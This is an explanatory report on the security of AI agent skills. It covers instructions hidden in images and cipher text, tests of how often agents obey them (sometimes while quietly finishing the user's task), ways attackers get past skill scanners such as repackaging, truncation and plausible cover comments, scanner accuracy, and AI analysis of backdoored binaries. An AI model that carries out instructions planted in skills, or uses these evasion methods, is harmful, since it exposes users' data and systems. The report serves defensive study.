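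Here $S$ is the skill, $r_k$ is the risk rating for the $k$-th imagined task, and $\tau$ (tau) is the threshold. One alarming task is enough to flag the skill, which suits a cautious gate, but each extra task raises the chance of flagging a harmless skill.

ExecScan detects image-only instructions mostly through image analysis. Its detection rate fell from 92% to 1% without image analysis, but only to 88% without the simulation. With a stronger model than the small one used in the main test, ExecScan caught all 100 instructions.

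Adding a warning to existing scanners' prompts was less dependable. Jia and colleagues added a warning that images may carry harmful instructions, then retested 50 packages. One scanner's miss rate fell from 88% to 18%, another's stayed at 98%, and a third's rose from 84% to 92%. A warning presumably helps only if the scanner's model receives the images and weighs them properly.

Divided instructions are harder for ExecScan to detect, probably because neither half looks like a command until a model combines them. But they are easier for ordinary scanners to catch, since part of the instruction is back in the text those scanners read. The six existing scanners together missed 91% of the image-only packages but only about half of the others.

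ExecScan's main weakness is false alarms. It flagged 2 of the 100 starting skills, which the researchers had chosen to be as clean as possible, but 27.4% of another 200 harmless ones. In a later test by Liao and colleagues, it flagged 37.5% of 200 harmless skills. A marketplace that rejected more than a third of honest submissions would soon lose contributors. Jia and colleagues themselves suggest using ExecScan as a second check or to choose what people should review.

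The later test also put ExecScan's overall detection rate at 70.0%. The average fell because the new test included substituted bytecode, 94% of which got past ExecScan. Its results for the text and image attacks were the same as before.

The checker that Liao and colleagues built to catch mismatched bytecode also reads images. It detected 89% to 91% of each image variant and wrongly flagged 10.0% of harmless skills, a much better balance. The two research teams overlap and built both the attack and the defenses, so an independent test would be valuable.

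### Do agents act on what they see?

An image that gets past a scanner does harm only if the agent acts on it. *MMSkillRisk* (2026) tested whether agents do, using 108 cases in isolated environments, each with an ordinary task and a skill whose teaching images contained an unauthorized instruction. Across nine combinations of a model and a harness (the program that runs the model as an agent), agents carried out the instruction in 43.1% of cases. The rate was 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and 81.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex.

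When the researchers moved the same instructions into the text of SKILL.md, the overall rate fell to 26.7%. Agents seem to have been less likely to treat instructions as suspicious in a labelled diagram than in a sentence. In 36.5% of the image cases, the agent carried out the harmful instruction and finished the user's task, so a user who checked only the result would have been satisfied.

For seven of the nine combinations, *MMSkillRisk* also traced how far each attack got. The agents opened the image in 99.9% of cases, recognized the instruction in 84.3%, and carried it out in 42.1%. The model Kimi K2.6 in Claude Code recognized the instruction in only 53.7% of cases but carried it out in 50.9%, so it carried out nearly every instruction it recognized. It would probably carry out more attacks if it could read images better. Its successor, Kimi K3, recognized the instruction in 99.1% of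 cases and carried it out in 17.6%.

When the clean SKILL.md was restored but the harmful pictures were left in, Kimi K3's rate in Codex fell from 38.0% to 7.4%, because the text no longer presented the pictures as steps to follow. A reviewer who finds a sentence telling the agent to do whatever an image shows therefore has good reason to open that image.

### Recovering an instruction and obeying it

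Encoded text shows even more clearly that noticing an instruction is different from obeying it. The Caesar cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet, so "tidy" moved three places becomes "wlgb". A reviewer can see the encoded text but not what it means.

Chen, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Encrypted Skills Can Become New Security Exploits*, tested eight models on 139 pairs, each made up of a harmful instruction and a legitimate task. In the simpler setting, one skill contained an instruction in Caesar cipher and a visible request to decode it, and another skill explained the cipher. In the layered setting, stronger encryption also protected the final instruction, and the agent had a tool that could decrypt it. In the table below, "recovered" means the agent obtained the complete instruction, and "carried out" means the intended effect then occurred.

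| Model | Simpler: recovered | Simpler: carried out | Layered: recovered | Layered: carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 53.2% | 31.7% | 71.2% | 40.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 46.8% | 20.9% | 26.6% | 7.2% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 84.2% | 47.5% | 93.5% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.4% | 5.8% | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.1% | 5.0% | 61.9% | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 25.9% | 11.5% | 94.2% | 29.5% |
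| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 55.4% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 60.4% | 20.1% | 36.0% | 2.2% |

In the simpler setting, Qwen3.8-27B recovered more instructions than Claude Sonnet 5.5 but carried out far fewer. The relation between the columns is

$$P(\text{carried out}) = P(\text{recovered}) \times P(\text{carried out} \mid \text{recovered})$$

The last factor was 7.3% for Qwen and 33.3% for Sonnet. Qwen would rank as more dangerous than Sonnet if a test measured only successful decoding. Measuring only harm would not distinguish an agent that refused from one that failed to decode.

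A defender should not rely on a model being poor at decoding hidden instructions. In the layered setting, GPT-6 Sol recovered 131 instructions instead of 36. It obeyed a smaller share of them, 31.3% instead of 44.4%, but still carried out more than twice as many. Removing the skill that explained the cipher did not reliably help either. Muse-Glimmer-30B worked out the cipher by itself and still carried out 46.0% of the instructions in the simpler setting.

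Decoding a message is not in itself a failure. In some layered runs, Qwen decoded the first message, identified it as a prompt injection and stopped, which is partly why its recovery rate fell. An agent that could not decode anything could not flag such a message, and would be useless for many legitimate jobs. It is safer to aim for an agent that can report a message's contents without following its instructions. A later section describes designs that give decoded text no authority.

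Blocking the whole run is a cruder defense. Anthropic's API ended 41 of Sonnet's 139 runs in the simpler setting with a refusal, leaving those users' tasks unfinished. Sonnet still carried out 20.1% of the instructions.

The high rates come from conditions that favored the attacker, since Chen and colleagues had shortened the skills before adding the encoded text. With the original, longer skills, the layered attack's success rate fell from 40.3% to 1.4% for Gemma-4-31B and from 36.0% to 8.6% for Muse-Glimmer-30B. Shortening the skills also changed their wording and layout, so length may not fully explain the drop. Still, long skills as people publish them are probably less vulnerable to this attack than the table suggests.

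### What checks at review can catch

Normalization, a standard first step in cleaning text, replaces variant forms of a character with one common form, such as an extra-wide A with an ordinary A. trackr.live's *Invisible Unicode Tags Smuggle Instructions Past Your LLM Filter* warns that the usual method, NFKC, does not delete tag characters, so a program has to remove their range explicitly. In some programming languages, one pass of deletion can leave fragments that combine into new tag characters, so the program should repeat the pass until nothing changes.

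Normalization also misses most look-alike letters from other alphabets. heise online's *New attack scam on GitHub and Co* describes how one substituted letter in a web address can send a program to a different site while the line looks unchanged. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, raised the problem in daniel.haxx.se's *detecting malicious unicode* (2025). When a reader there mentioned GitHub's new warning, the reply was that it "doesn't help us here", since the substituted letter is visible. GitHub told Stenberg it was working on a fix. Flagging every character outside ASCII would catch the swap and suits most source code, but it would flag nearly every line of a skill written in Greek.

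A program that reveals hidden characters works well for the ones on its list. A rule for tag characters misses the private-use characters that Aikido found, and it misses encodings based on variation selectors, which normally adjust the appearance of the preceding character. The check should cover every invisible character, with exceptions for known uses. It should also run on the original file, because a log of the cleaned text will not show that anything was wrong. If the reviewer approves a cleaned copy, the agent has to receive that same copy, or the cleaning itself will make the text the agent acts on differ from the text the reviewer inspected.

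A person or model reading the images catches instructions that are legible in the picture, but not data stored invisibly in the image file, like the data that veganmosfet's agent extracted without being asked. To find that data, a reviewer would have to examine the file's contents rather than the picture.

Encoded text is the easiest of these to notice but the hardest to judge. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Cisco's skill scanner flagged 4.3% of the skills with a Caesar-cipher message and 2.9% of those with a layered one, and another scanner, SkillRisk, flagged none. A person reading SKILL.md would have seen a line of gibberish followed by a request to decode it. Without breaking the cipher, a reviewer can ask why a skill for editing slides contains one and refuse the skill until its author supplies the plain text.

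## How much do automated scanners catch?

Many public marketplaces run skill scanners on submissions because they hold far more skills than people could read. The Hacker News (2026) reported that early that year the security company Koi audited 2,857 skills on ClawHub, the marketplace for an AI assistant called OpenClaw, and found 341 malicious ones. Of these, 335 listed a fake prerequisite that was really Atomic Stealer, a program that steals data from Macs. Koi named the campaign ClawHavoc.

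Many such skills need no harmful code of their own. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reproduces part of a skill that supposedly analyzes lost Bitcoin. The skill's "Prerequisites" section has instructions for Windows users to download and run a program, and for Mac users to copy a script from a web page into the terminal. These instructions are in ordinary English, and the harmful program is stored outside the skill.

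### Risky is not the same as malicious

Estimates of how common malicious skills are vary widely. Bitdefender found that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analyzed in the platform's first weeks were malicious, according to Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks. *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) confirmed far fewer in two other registries. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited ClawHub after it had grown much larger, and also describes a survey by the security company Snyk.

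| Where the skills came from | Examined | Flagged as risky | Confirmed malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub, early 2026 (Koi) | 2,857 | Not given | 341 (11.9%) |
| ClawHub and skills.sh (Snyk) | 3,984 | 1,467 (36.8%) | 76 (1.9%) |
| skills.rest and skillsmp.com, January 2026 | 98,380 | 4,287 (4.4%) | 157 (0.16%) |
| ClawHub, later snapshot | 66,157 | Not given | 627 (0.95%) |

The totals come from different marketplaces and dates, and a single publisher can account for much of a total. Liu and colleagues attribute 54.1% of their confirmed cases to one actor, who used a template to imitate well-known brands.

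The gap between the last two columns matters more for scanners. A script that reads a password from the computer's settings may be logging in to a service or stealing the password. To tell which, Liu and colleagues ran all 4,287 suspicious skills in isolated environments with fake credentials. Only 762 did anything that needed a closer look, and two researchers confirmed 157 of those as malicious.

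Liu and colleagues put the precision of their verification at 99.6%, but when Yang and colleagues reviewed the same 157 skills, they upheld only 95 as malicious. They judged 34 benign and the other 28 risky or unclear. They required evidence that a skill's author meant to compromise the user, which is hard to establish from a folder of files.

### How a scanner reaches a verdict

Zhao and colleagues describe a malicious presentation skill that shows why scanners combine several methods. Its SKILL.md explains how to edit a slide deck, then requires the agent to run a "backup" script that uploads the finished deck to an outside server. The instruction looks like routine housekeeping, and many legitimate scripts upload files.

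Pattern rules search the files for known signs of trouble, such as an upload command or the usual location of a private key. They are fast and produce the same result every time. A rule could find the upload in the backup script, but it could not determine whether the user wanted it.

Program analysis breaks code into its grammatical parts and follows data from where it enters to where it leaves. Here it would show that the file the agent passes to the script is the file that goes to the server. Most such tools stop at the edge of the code. Zhao and colleagues extend theirs to the prose by having a language model translate each instruction into statements of the form

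$$v_i = f(a_1, \dots, a_k)$$

where $f$ is one of a short list of operations, such as reading a file or sending data, $a_1$ to $a_k$ are its inputs, and $v_i$ is its result. "Read the private key and upload it" becomes $v_0 = \text{read\_file}(\text{key})$ followed by $\text{http\_post}(\text{address}, v_0)$. Because $v_0$ appears in both statements, the scanner knows that the key leaves the machine. It then joins the translated prose to the code and applies fixed rules to the whole. On 117 malicious and 117 benign skills, averaged over five models, this method caught 95.2% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 24% of the others.

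A language model can also judge a skill by reading it and reporting anything suspicious. It might well flag an instruction to send a backup to an unknown party's server.

The scanner then has to turn all these findings into one decision. As Yang and colleagues ran it, Cisco's scanner blocks a skill if its worst finding is serious enough:

$$\text{BLOCK} \iff \max_i s_i \ge \text{HIGH}$$

Here $s_i$ is the severity of the $i$-th finding. The model can add findings or raise their severity, but cannot remove what the rules found. SkillSpector, NVIDIA's scanner, adds severities up instead:

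$$\text{BLOCK} \iff m \sum_{i \in K} s_i \ge \tau$$

$K$ is the set of findings that survive a second review by a language model, $m$ is a multiplier for skills that contain executable scripts, and $\tau$ is the threshold.

Adding a model to Cisco's scanner raised the share of malicious skills it caught from 36.1% to between 88.1% and 95.1%, depending on the model, but also raised its false positive rate from 12.0% to about 17%. SkillSpector's false positive rate fell from 17.3% to 7.0% with one model and rose to 22.2% with another.

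Scanners that use a language model often detect an attack but let it through. Yang and colleagues found that, depending on the scanner, 64% to 90% of misses came from findings that the scanner had rated too low or dismissed on review. One scanner, skill-vetter, is a skill that guides a coding agent through an inspection. In 92 of its 177 misses, it flagged harmful instructions but dismissed them because the package contained no code to carry them out. ClawHavoc's fake prerequisites also relied on instructions rather than code in the package.

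Verdicts can also change from one scan to the next. Over three runs on one set of skills from real marketplaces, SkillSpector gave inconsistent verdicts for 57.4% of the skills, and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard did so for 64.3%. Cisco offers a mode that runs the model several times and keeps only the findings that most runs share. This should reduce random errors, but it cannot remove errors that recur in every run.

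### Files that scanners skip

Providers charge for language models by the token, and each model can process only a limited amount of text at once. At the prices Yang and colleagues used, one scan costs between 0.04 cents and 55 cents, depending on the scanner and model. Scanning all 85,130 skills they collected from ClawHub would cost between about $34 and $47,000. The expensive scans were no more accurate on average, so a marketplace has little reason to pay for them.

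Automated scanners save money by not reading everything. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nine scanners and found that each left out certain folders, file types, binary files or text beyond a length limit. Some read only SKILL.md. Others skip folders that normally hold version history, build output or documentation, which are large and usually uninteresting. VentureBeat reports that three leading scanners do not inspect bundled test files, although a developer's ordinary testing tools will run them with full local permissions.

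Apart from cost, there is a good reason to limit how much of a skill the model reads. Trail of Bits notes that a large skill can fill the model's context and make it less precise about the parts that matter most. But whoever writes a skill can place harmful code beyond the limit. In one Trail of Bits test, ClawHub's scanner cut off a very long file before reaching the harmful code far down in it. Scanners can also miss attacks this way without such careful placement. Yang and colleagues found that in 39 of the 66 cases where Cisco's scanner with a language model failed to spot the attack at all, the instructions had exceeded the size limit, so the model never received them.

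Cisco's scanner treats insufficient coverage as a serious finding, which leads to rejection. Yang and colleagues count the resulting rejections of harmless skills as errors, because an unread file is not evidence of malice. That is fair if the verdict is supposed to mean "malicious". But for a gate that decides what may run, it is sensible to refuse whatever the scanner could not examine, and the report to the author can give that as the reason.

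### Authors who can test before they submit

Many scanners are open source, so an attacker can run them privately and revise a skill until it passes. In July 2026, Ji and colleagues, a team based at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, tested how well disguised skills evade scanners. They took 1,613 malicious skills from a ClawHub archive and repackaged them, moving the harmful part out of the scanner's view so that it reappeared only when an agent ran the skill. Each of eight scanners accepted more than 90% of the skills it had flagged before repackaging. Rewriting the suspicious parts without moving them got more than 80% of skills past most of the scanners that rely on fixed rules.

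The figure applies to each scanner separately, and does not mean that 90% would pass all eight. The two scanners that used a language model were tested on a sample of only 100 skills because they were expensive to run. The skills in the collection all matched published lists of known threats, which suits a study of evasion but gives little indication of how many unknown attacks the scanners would find. In a further test on 622 malicious skills, Cisco's detection rate fell from 98.6% to 9.6% after repackaging. The detection rate of the same team's sandbox tool, which a later section covers, fell much less.

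In June 2026, Trail of Bits used simpler methods to get malicious skills past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and the three services that check skills.sh, another marketplace. Three of its four test skills, including the Word document and the poisoned formatting skill described earlier, took less than an hour in total to devise and build.

The fourth skill took a few hours, mostly to get the wording right. It set the user's package managers, the tools that download software libraries, to fetch everything from a server an attacker would control. Comments in the script described the server as a company's internal mirror. Nothing in the skill was hidden or encoded, but Cisco's scanner, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the script, treated the server as genuine and rated the risk as low. It flagged that sharing the skill might reveal the company's network layout, but not that the company might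 be fictional.

### Honest skills that look suspicious

A scanner cannot reject all such explanations, because legitimate skills need them too. Anthropic's official skills for Word, Excel and PowerPoint files include a script that helps LibreOffice run in sandboxes that block a certain kind of local connection. The script makes LibreOffice load a compiled library that replaces some of LibreOffice's normal behavior. If the temporary folder already contains a library with the right name, the script uses it. Otherwise, the script compiles one from source code that it contains.

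Trail of Bits found it hard to imagine a skill doing anything more suspicious, but Cisco's language model rated the behavior low risk because of the explanation in the script, and a pattern rule rated it medium. The low rating was right about the script's intent. But if an attacker put another library in that folder first, the script would load it without anyone checking its contents. Blocking this behavior would mean rejecting a widely used official skill, while a scanner that accepts the explanation will also accept the fictional company's server.

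Ordinary features cause most false alarms. Yang and colleagues classified 2,790 findings behind wrongly blocked skills, and 36% concerned access to credentials or local settings. For example, a phone-call skill was flagged for sending its access key to the service that issued it, which is how the skill logs in. Another 19% concerned code that an attacker might in theory exploit, but an attacker's input could reach the code in only 1% of those cases.

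### Detection rates beside false alarms

Liao and colleagues tested eight scanners in October 2026 on 500 attacks and 200 harmless skills. The table also shows how each scanner would perform in a marketplace of 10,000 skills, 100 of them malicious. This 1% rate is close to the one Zhao and colleagues confirmed on ClawHub.

| Scanner | Attacks caught | Harmless skills flagged | Found per 10,000 | False alarms per 10,000 |
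|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillFortify | 8.6% | 50.0% | 9 | 4,950 |
| Cisco | 24.2% | 33.5% | 24 | 3,317 |
| Vetter | 42.0% | 49.0% | 42 | 4,851 |
| Auditor | 44.2% | 0.0% | 44 | 0 |
| SlowMist | 45.0% | 0.0% | 45 | 0 |
| HSS | 53.0% | 97.0% | 53 | 9,603 |
| ExecScan | 70.0% | 37.5% | 70 | 3,713 |
| EAV (the team's own) | 92.8% | 10.0% | 93 | 990 |

Judged by detection alone, HSS comes third. But it flagged harmless skills more often than attacks, so a warning from it is weak evidence that a skill is safe. The chance that a flagged skill is malicious is

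$$P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

where $r$ is the share of attacks caught, $f$ is the false positive rate and $\pi$ is the share of skills that are malicious. With $\pi$ at 1%, the result for HSS is 0.55%, lower than for a skill picked at random. A reviewer would have to go through 9,656 warnings to find 53 attacks, and 47 more would be among the few skills that had passed. For EAV the result is 8.6%, or about one real attack in every twelve warnings. A small team could work through those.

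Auditor and SlowMist raised no false alarms on 200 harmless skills, but the true rate for each could still be as high as about 1.5%, which would mean roughly 150 false alarms in the marketplace. The choice of harmless skills affects the measured rate even more. HSS flagged 3 of the 100 clean skills that Liao and colleagues built their attacks from, but 97% of the other 200, which came from official repositories and vetted websites.

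All five kinds of attack in this test were also designed to evade scanners. In November, Yang and colleagues tested six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills from existing collections. The ranges cover three language models.

| Detector | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rules | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| skillscan-security (rules only) | 85.1% | 50.4% |
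| Cisco, rules only | 36.1% | 12.0% |
| Cisco with a model | 88.1–95.1% | 16.6–17.8% |
| SkillSpector, rules only | 52.0% | 17.3% |
| SkillSpector with a model | 68.7–94.2% | 7.0–22.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 79.8–87.5% | 7.3–13.6% |
| skill-vetter | 92.4–94.6% | 6.3–30.8% |

These results are much better, and they suggest that a good scanner stops most attackers who make no special effort to avoid it, but they don't carry over to attackers who do. Scanners did worse in other tests, even without evasion. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), Cisco's scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones, and adding a small language model made both figures worse.

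SkillSpector warns against installing 45.8% of the ClawHub skills it has audited. If about 1% of those skills are malicious, at least 97 of every 100 warnings are wrong, and users will learn to ignore them.

Many papers rank scanners by F1, a score that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct. F1 can be misleading when a test contains more attacks than harmless skills. A program that flagged everything would have scored 83% in the October test, ahead of every scanner except EAV, and 75% in the November test. The security company Adversa AI, which ran eight open-source scanners with their language models switched off, reports that none beat such a program when the test included 4,000 harmless skills.

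### Repairs and recommendations

Some of the faults can be fixed. Trail of Bits sent Cisco a change that extends the scanner's code analysis to JavaScript and TypeScript and adds a strict mode that rejects file types the scanner cannot read. Cisco's *Skill Scanner* documentation now also lists an integrity check for Python bytecode. But in October, Liao and colleagues still got 95 of 100 packages with unfaithful bytecode past the configuration they tested. ClawHub avoids that problem by accepting only listed file types, which exclude compiled programs and archives. Trail of Bits thinks skill authors lose nothing important under this restriction.

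Yang and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's instructions to address the errors they had found. On one set of new skills, with GPT-5.4 as the model, false alarms fell from 66 to 9 out of 150, and the scanner missed fewer attacks. The gains depended on the model. With Qwen3.6, on a benchmark they had not used before, the revised version missed 114 of 154 malicious skills, slightly more than the original.

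Cisco's *FAQ* for its scanner says that a clean scan does not mean a skill is safe and that human review remains essential. Ji and colleagues would use scanners as a lightweight first filter and base the decision to trust a skill on something else.

Trail of Bits concludes that no amount of scanning can reliably detect malicious skills. It advises organizations to keep their own curated collection of skills and to avoid using public marketplaces for agents that handle anything sensitive. They should know where each skill comes from, pin the version they approved, and control who may add or update one. This would have kept out the ClawHavoc skills, which came from strangers. It would have done less against the xz backdoor, which arrived in a signed release from an established maintainer. A curator who accepts compiled files therefore still needs a way to find out what is in them.

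## Can AI models read compiled code well enough to vouch for it?

AI agents have become good at explaining compiled programs, but vouching for one, that is, assuring somebody that it contains nothing harmful, is harder, and there is much less evidence that they can do it. Until recently, a curator who wanted to know what was in a compiled file needed a reverse engineer, a specialist who works out what a program does without its source. Many developers now ask an AI agent instead. InfoQ's *Reverse Engineer Anything Project Brings AI Agents to Binary Analysis* (2026) describes an open-source project, with over 200,000 stars on GitHub, that connects agents such as Claude Code and Codex to reverse engineers' tools.

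### From bytes back to something like source

Reverse engineering undoes the compiler's work as far as possible. The table shows one step of a backdoor in four forms, using examples from Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*. The step searches a network message for an option numbered 224.

| Form | The same step |
|---|---|
| Bytes in the file | `ba e0 00 00 00` |
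| Assembly | `mov edx, 0xe0` |
| Decompiled code | `FUN_00130550(pcVar41, param_4, 0xe0, 1)` |
| Original source | `option_find(mess, sz, 224, 1)` |

A disassembler produces the second row from the first, mostly by looking up each instruction. Here `ba` means "put the following number in the storage slot called edx", and the number is 224, which is e0 in hexadecimal. A decompiler then analyzes many instructions together and writes approximate C code. Ghidra, a free tool from the US National Security Agency, and the commercial IDA Pro both do this. The decompiler's output shows that the program calls a function with four inputs, one of which is 224. The decompiler can't recover the function's original name, so it generates one from the address.

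Compilation removes comments, most names and the division of the program into files, and it rearranges the code for speed. In this backdoor, one source instruction to copy text became a loop that moves eight bytes at a time, followed by separate steps for any leftover bytes. Lindsay Kaye of HUMAN Security says in Help Net Security's *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (2026) that decompilers cannot perfectly rebuild the original and that analysts lose a lot of context. Deliberate scrambling, called obfuscation, makes this worse.

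Compiled code keeps some readable clues, including much of the program's fixed text. A program that calls functions from shared libraries also has to name them, so a call that runs a command often remains readable. Analysts start from these clues. According to *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026), they then usually map the program's structure, find the branches that matter, recognize the algorithm, work out what input would produce the behavior in question, and build something that produces that input.

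### One backdoor found and another excused

Grabowski and colleagues built a benchmark called BinaryAudit to test whether agents can find backdoors in compiled code. They worked with Michał Kowalczyk, an experienced reverse engineer, to insert backdoors into open-source network programs, then compiled the programs and gave them to agents along with Ghidra and similar free tools. Most tasks required an agent to give the address of the function that contained the backdoor. The backdoors were simple enough for a skilled person to spot fairly easily.

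One backdoor, in the web server lighttpd, ran any command that arrived in an undocumented line of a web request and returned the output. Claude Opus 4.5 found it within five minutes. The model first searched the program and its 26 libraries for suspicious text, without success. It then listed the functions that each library imported and noticed that one library could run commands. There might have been a good reason for this, so the model found the function that ran them, decompiled it, and saw that the command came from the web request. It then confirmed that the server used that function.

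The model had some luck, because an attacker could have given the function a less revealing name. The name, which was still readable in the library, described the function as checking a debug header, and the model called this a classic backdoor pattern before it had decompiled the code.

Another backdoor was in dnsmasq, a program that assigns addresses to devices on a network. Seven added lines took the contents of option 224 from a network message and ran them as a command. Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function and saw the instruction that runs a command. It decided this was probably dnsmasq's normal feature for running a script when it assigns an address, and moved on to other functions without ever checking where the command came from.

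The guess was plausible because dnsmasq does have such a feature, but it relied on knowledge of the genuine program to explain the altered one as innocent. The risk of this mistake is especially high when the file is a modified copy of well-known software, as in the xz attack.

Opus 4.6 passed 49% of the tasks, Gemini 3 Pro 44% and Opus 4.5 37%. On clean programs, the models reported nonexistent problems 28% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, claimed that a setting would let an attacker run commands, but the source code showed that the program only read the setting as a number. The tools caused some of the difficulty. Grabowski and colleagues left out programs written in Go because the free decompilers could not handle them, although IDA Pro could.

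### Higher scores on a different test

In *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) gave agents a broader test called SRE-Bench. Specialists spent over 5,000 hours writing 19 programs from scratch, averaging about 16,900 lines each, and kept them private so that no model could have seen them in training. The programs were compiled in different ways, some with heavy protection against analysis, to produce 262 test files with six tasks each. For a compression program, for example, the agent had to write a decoder that restored archived files exactly. For an imitation of malware, it had to write a tool that removed every trace of the program without damaging the user's data. A test file counts as solved only if the agent completes all six tasks.

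Keeping the programs private made a large difference. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all eight builds of a lightly altered version of a public compression program, at about $2 and ten minutes per build. It solved seven of eight builds of a new program of realistic size that did the same job, at about $31 and 95 minutes per build.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 88.0% of SRE-Bench in one attempt and 99.2% within four. It also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% in one attempt, while the headline figure in the SRE-Bench paper is 31.5%. Both GPT-5.6 Sol figures are correct because they come from different tests of the model. Spence and colleagues report both, but give OpenAI's figure as 55.8%.

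| Model | Public setting, share of graded runs | Public setting, share of all 262 | Providers' setting, one attempt | Providers' setting, within four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.3% | 56.9% | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 82.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 30.5% | 55.8% | 68.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 26.9% | 22.9% | Not tested | Not tested |

In the public setting, every model ran in the same simple agent program, with the model's security safeguards on and a limit of 500 steps and six hours. In the providers' setting, OpenAI's models ran in Codex and Anthropic's in Claude Code, without those safeguards or limits. Refusals explain little of the gap between Sol's scores in the two settings, since only 8 of its 262 public runs failed to produce a gradable result. The comparison does not separate the effects of the agent program, the limits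 and the safeguards. Scores also depend on thinking time, and Sol's one-attempt score in the providers' setting fell from 55.8% at maximum effort to 5.8% at medium. OpenAI reports each model's best score at any effort setting, so a developer who uses ordinary settings should not expect the published score.

Refusals matter much more for Astra. In the public setting, 81 of its runs produced nothing to grade, mainly because the model declined on security grounds. These included every run on the games and the firmware. If those 81 runs count as failures, Astra's score drops from 82.3% to 56.9%. OpenAI plans looser safeguards for defenders who analyze malware, but the model may refuse to examine a suspicious file for a team without that access.

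Still, the improvement within SRE-Bench is large. When programs were protected against analysis, Sol's average fell from 4.69 tasks out of six to 2.50 and Fable 5.1's from 5.33 to 0.32, while Astra's fell by only 0.10. Removing the names from a program lowered the four weakest models' scores by 50% to 71% but did not lower Astra's. Revealing names, like the one in lighttpd, seem to help stronger models less.

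Some models can now read small programs without a disassembler. ilSoftware.it's *Niente sorgenti né disassembler* describes experiments in which George Xenos and Sotiris Giannopoulos gave GPT-6.1 Sol only a program's bytes, written as text. The model worked out the options of a small statistics program and found a bug in it. It also correctly identified a 4,608-byte piece of malware as a loader for code from elsewhere. The programs were no larger than 70 KB because bytes written as text quickly fill a model's context.

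These results do not continue a trend from BinaryAudit's 49%, because the tasks differ. In BinaryAudit, the task was to determine whether a program contained something harmful, and some programs were clean. In SRE-Bench, there is always something to find, and the instructions tell the agent what kind of thing it is.

The games in SRE-Bench are the part most like a hunt for backdoors, because the agent must trigger six hidden behaviors that never occur in normal play. In the providers' setting, Astra found all six in about 68% of single attempts, but in only 36% when the game was written in Rust. Sol found all six in about 12.5%. Finding all six is the right standard for deciding whether to trust a file, because one missed backdoor is enough to make it unsafe.

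### Agents and human analysts on the same files

Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Machines*, compared nine models with people on two small programs, a custom network service and an encrypted file manager. The human results came from an experiment by Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) with 48 participants. Each program had seven points to understand, such as how it generated its passwords. The models used IDA Pro and, like the people, could read the programs but not run them. Each model tried each program five times. Another model graded the reports, and people checked a sample.

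An ordinary statistical test can fail to find a difference simply because there is too little data. Doria and colleagues therefore asked whether they could rule out that an agent was more than one point worse than the top human group:

$$H_0:\ \mu_{\text{agent}} - \mu_{\text{human}} \le -1$$

Here each $\mu$ is an average score out of seven. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 passed this test on both programs, and the other six did not. So three models match good human analysts to within a point on compact puzzles. That margin is wide for vouching for a file, because the point a model misses could be the one that matters.

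The agents also searched differently from people, who followed the program's structure and kept returning to functions they had already seen. The strong agents jumped around, collected a lot of code and rarely went back. This was fast and covered about as much of each program as people did, but the model missed the dnsmasq backdoor because it never returned to the function it had explained too quickly.

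Fitting all of a program's code into a model's context becomes impractical as programs grow. In a sample of 4,000 real programs, the share too long for a million-token context, even as decompiled code, ranged from 1.9% to 39.1% depending on the group. Assembly takes about twice as many tokens.

It is unclear how much extra effort helps. Benkraouda and colleagues ran nine models on 88 puzzles and found that agents usually failed at understanding what the code did, after they had recovered its structure. A larger budget or more reasoning effort fixed few of those failures. On SRE-Bench, however, more effort helped Sol enormously. The two tests used different models, puzzles and agent programs, so neither result shows how much a user would gain by paying for a longer run.

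### Rebuilding whole programs

In November 2026 the security company Intezer had agents write new source code for existing programs, not just explain them. Help Net Security's *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* lists the targets as the work-chat application Slack, Apple's file manager Finder, and TinyTurla-NG, a backdoor that Cisco's researchers attribute to a hacking group called Turla. To meet Intezer's conditions for success, the new code had to be readable enough to maintain, resemble good human-written source, compile only from what the agents wrote, contain no bundled third-party libraries, and behave identically to the original.

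The agents rebuilt TinyTurla-NG in about 3,100 lines, with GPT-5.6 Sol directing the work and Kimi K3 in supporting roles.

| Measure | Original | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 291,840 bytes | 296,960 bytes |
| Functions | 1,041 | 1,072 |
| Imported functions and other symbols | Same | Same |

BinDiff, a tool that compares the structure of compiled programs, matched 1,034 of the original functions and rated the two programs 92.8% similar. Intezer's researchers treat this score as a measure of structure, and they checked behavior separately by translating the machine code into a readable form and comparing each rebuilt function with its original.

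The rebuilt Slack ran well enough for the team to add an autocomplete feature. However, the agents had to write a substitute for Slack's server, which nobody can download. The rebuilt Finder still had gaps, for example in how it handled files stored online. Intezer did not say how long the work took or what it cost.

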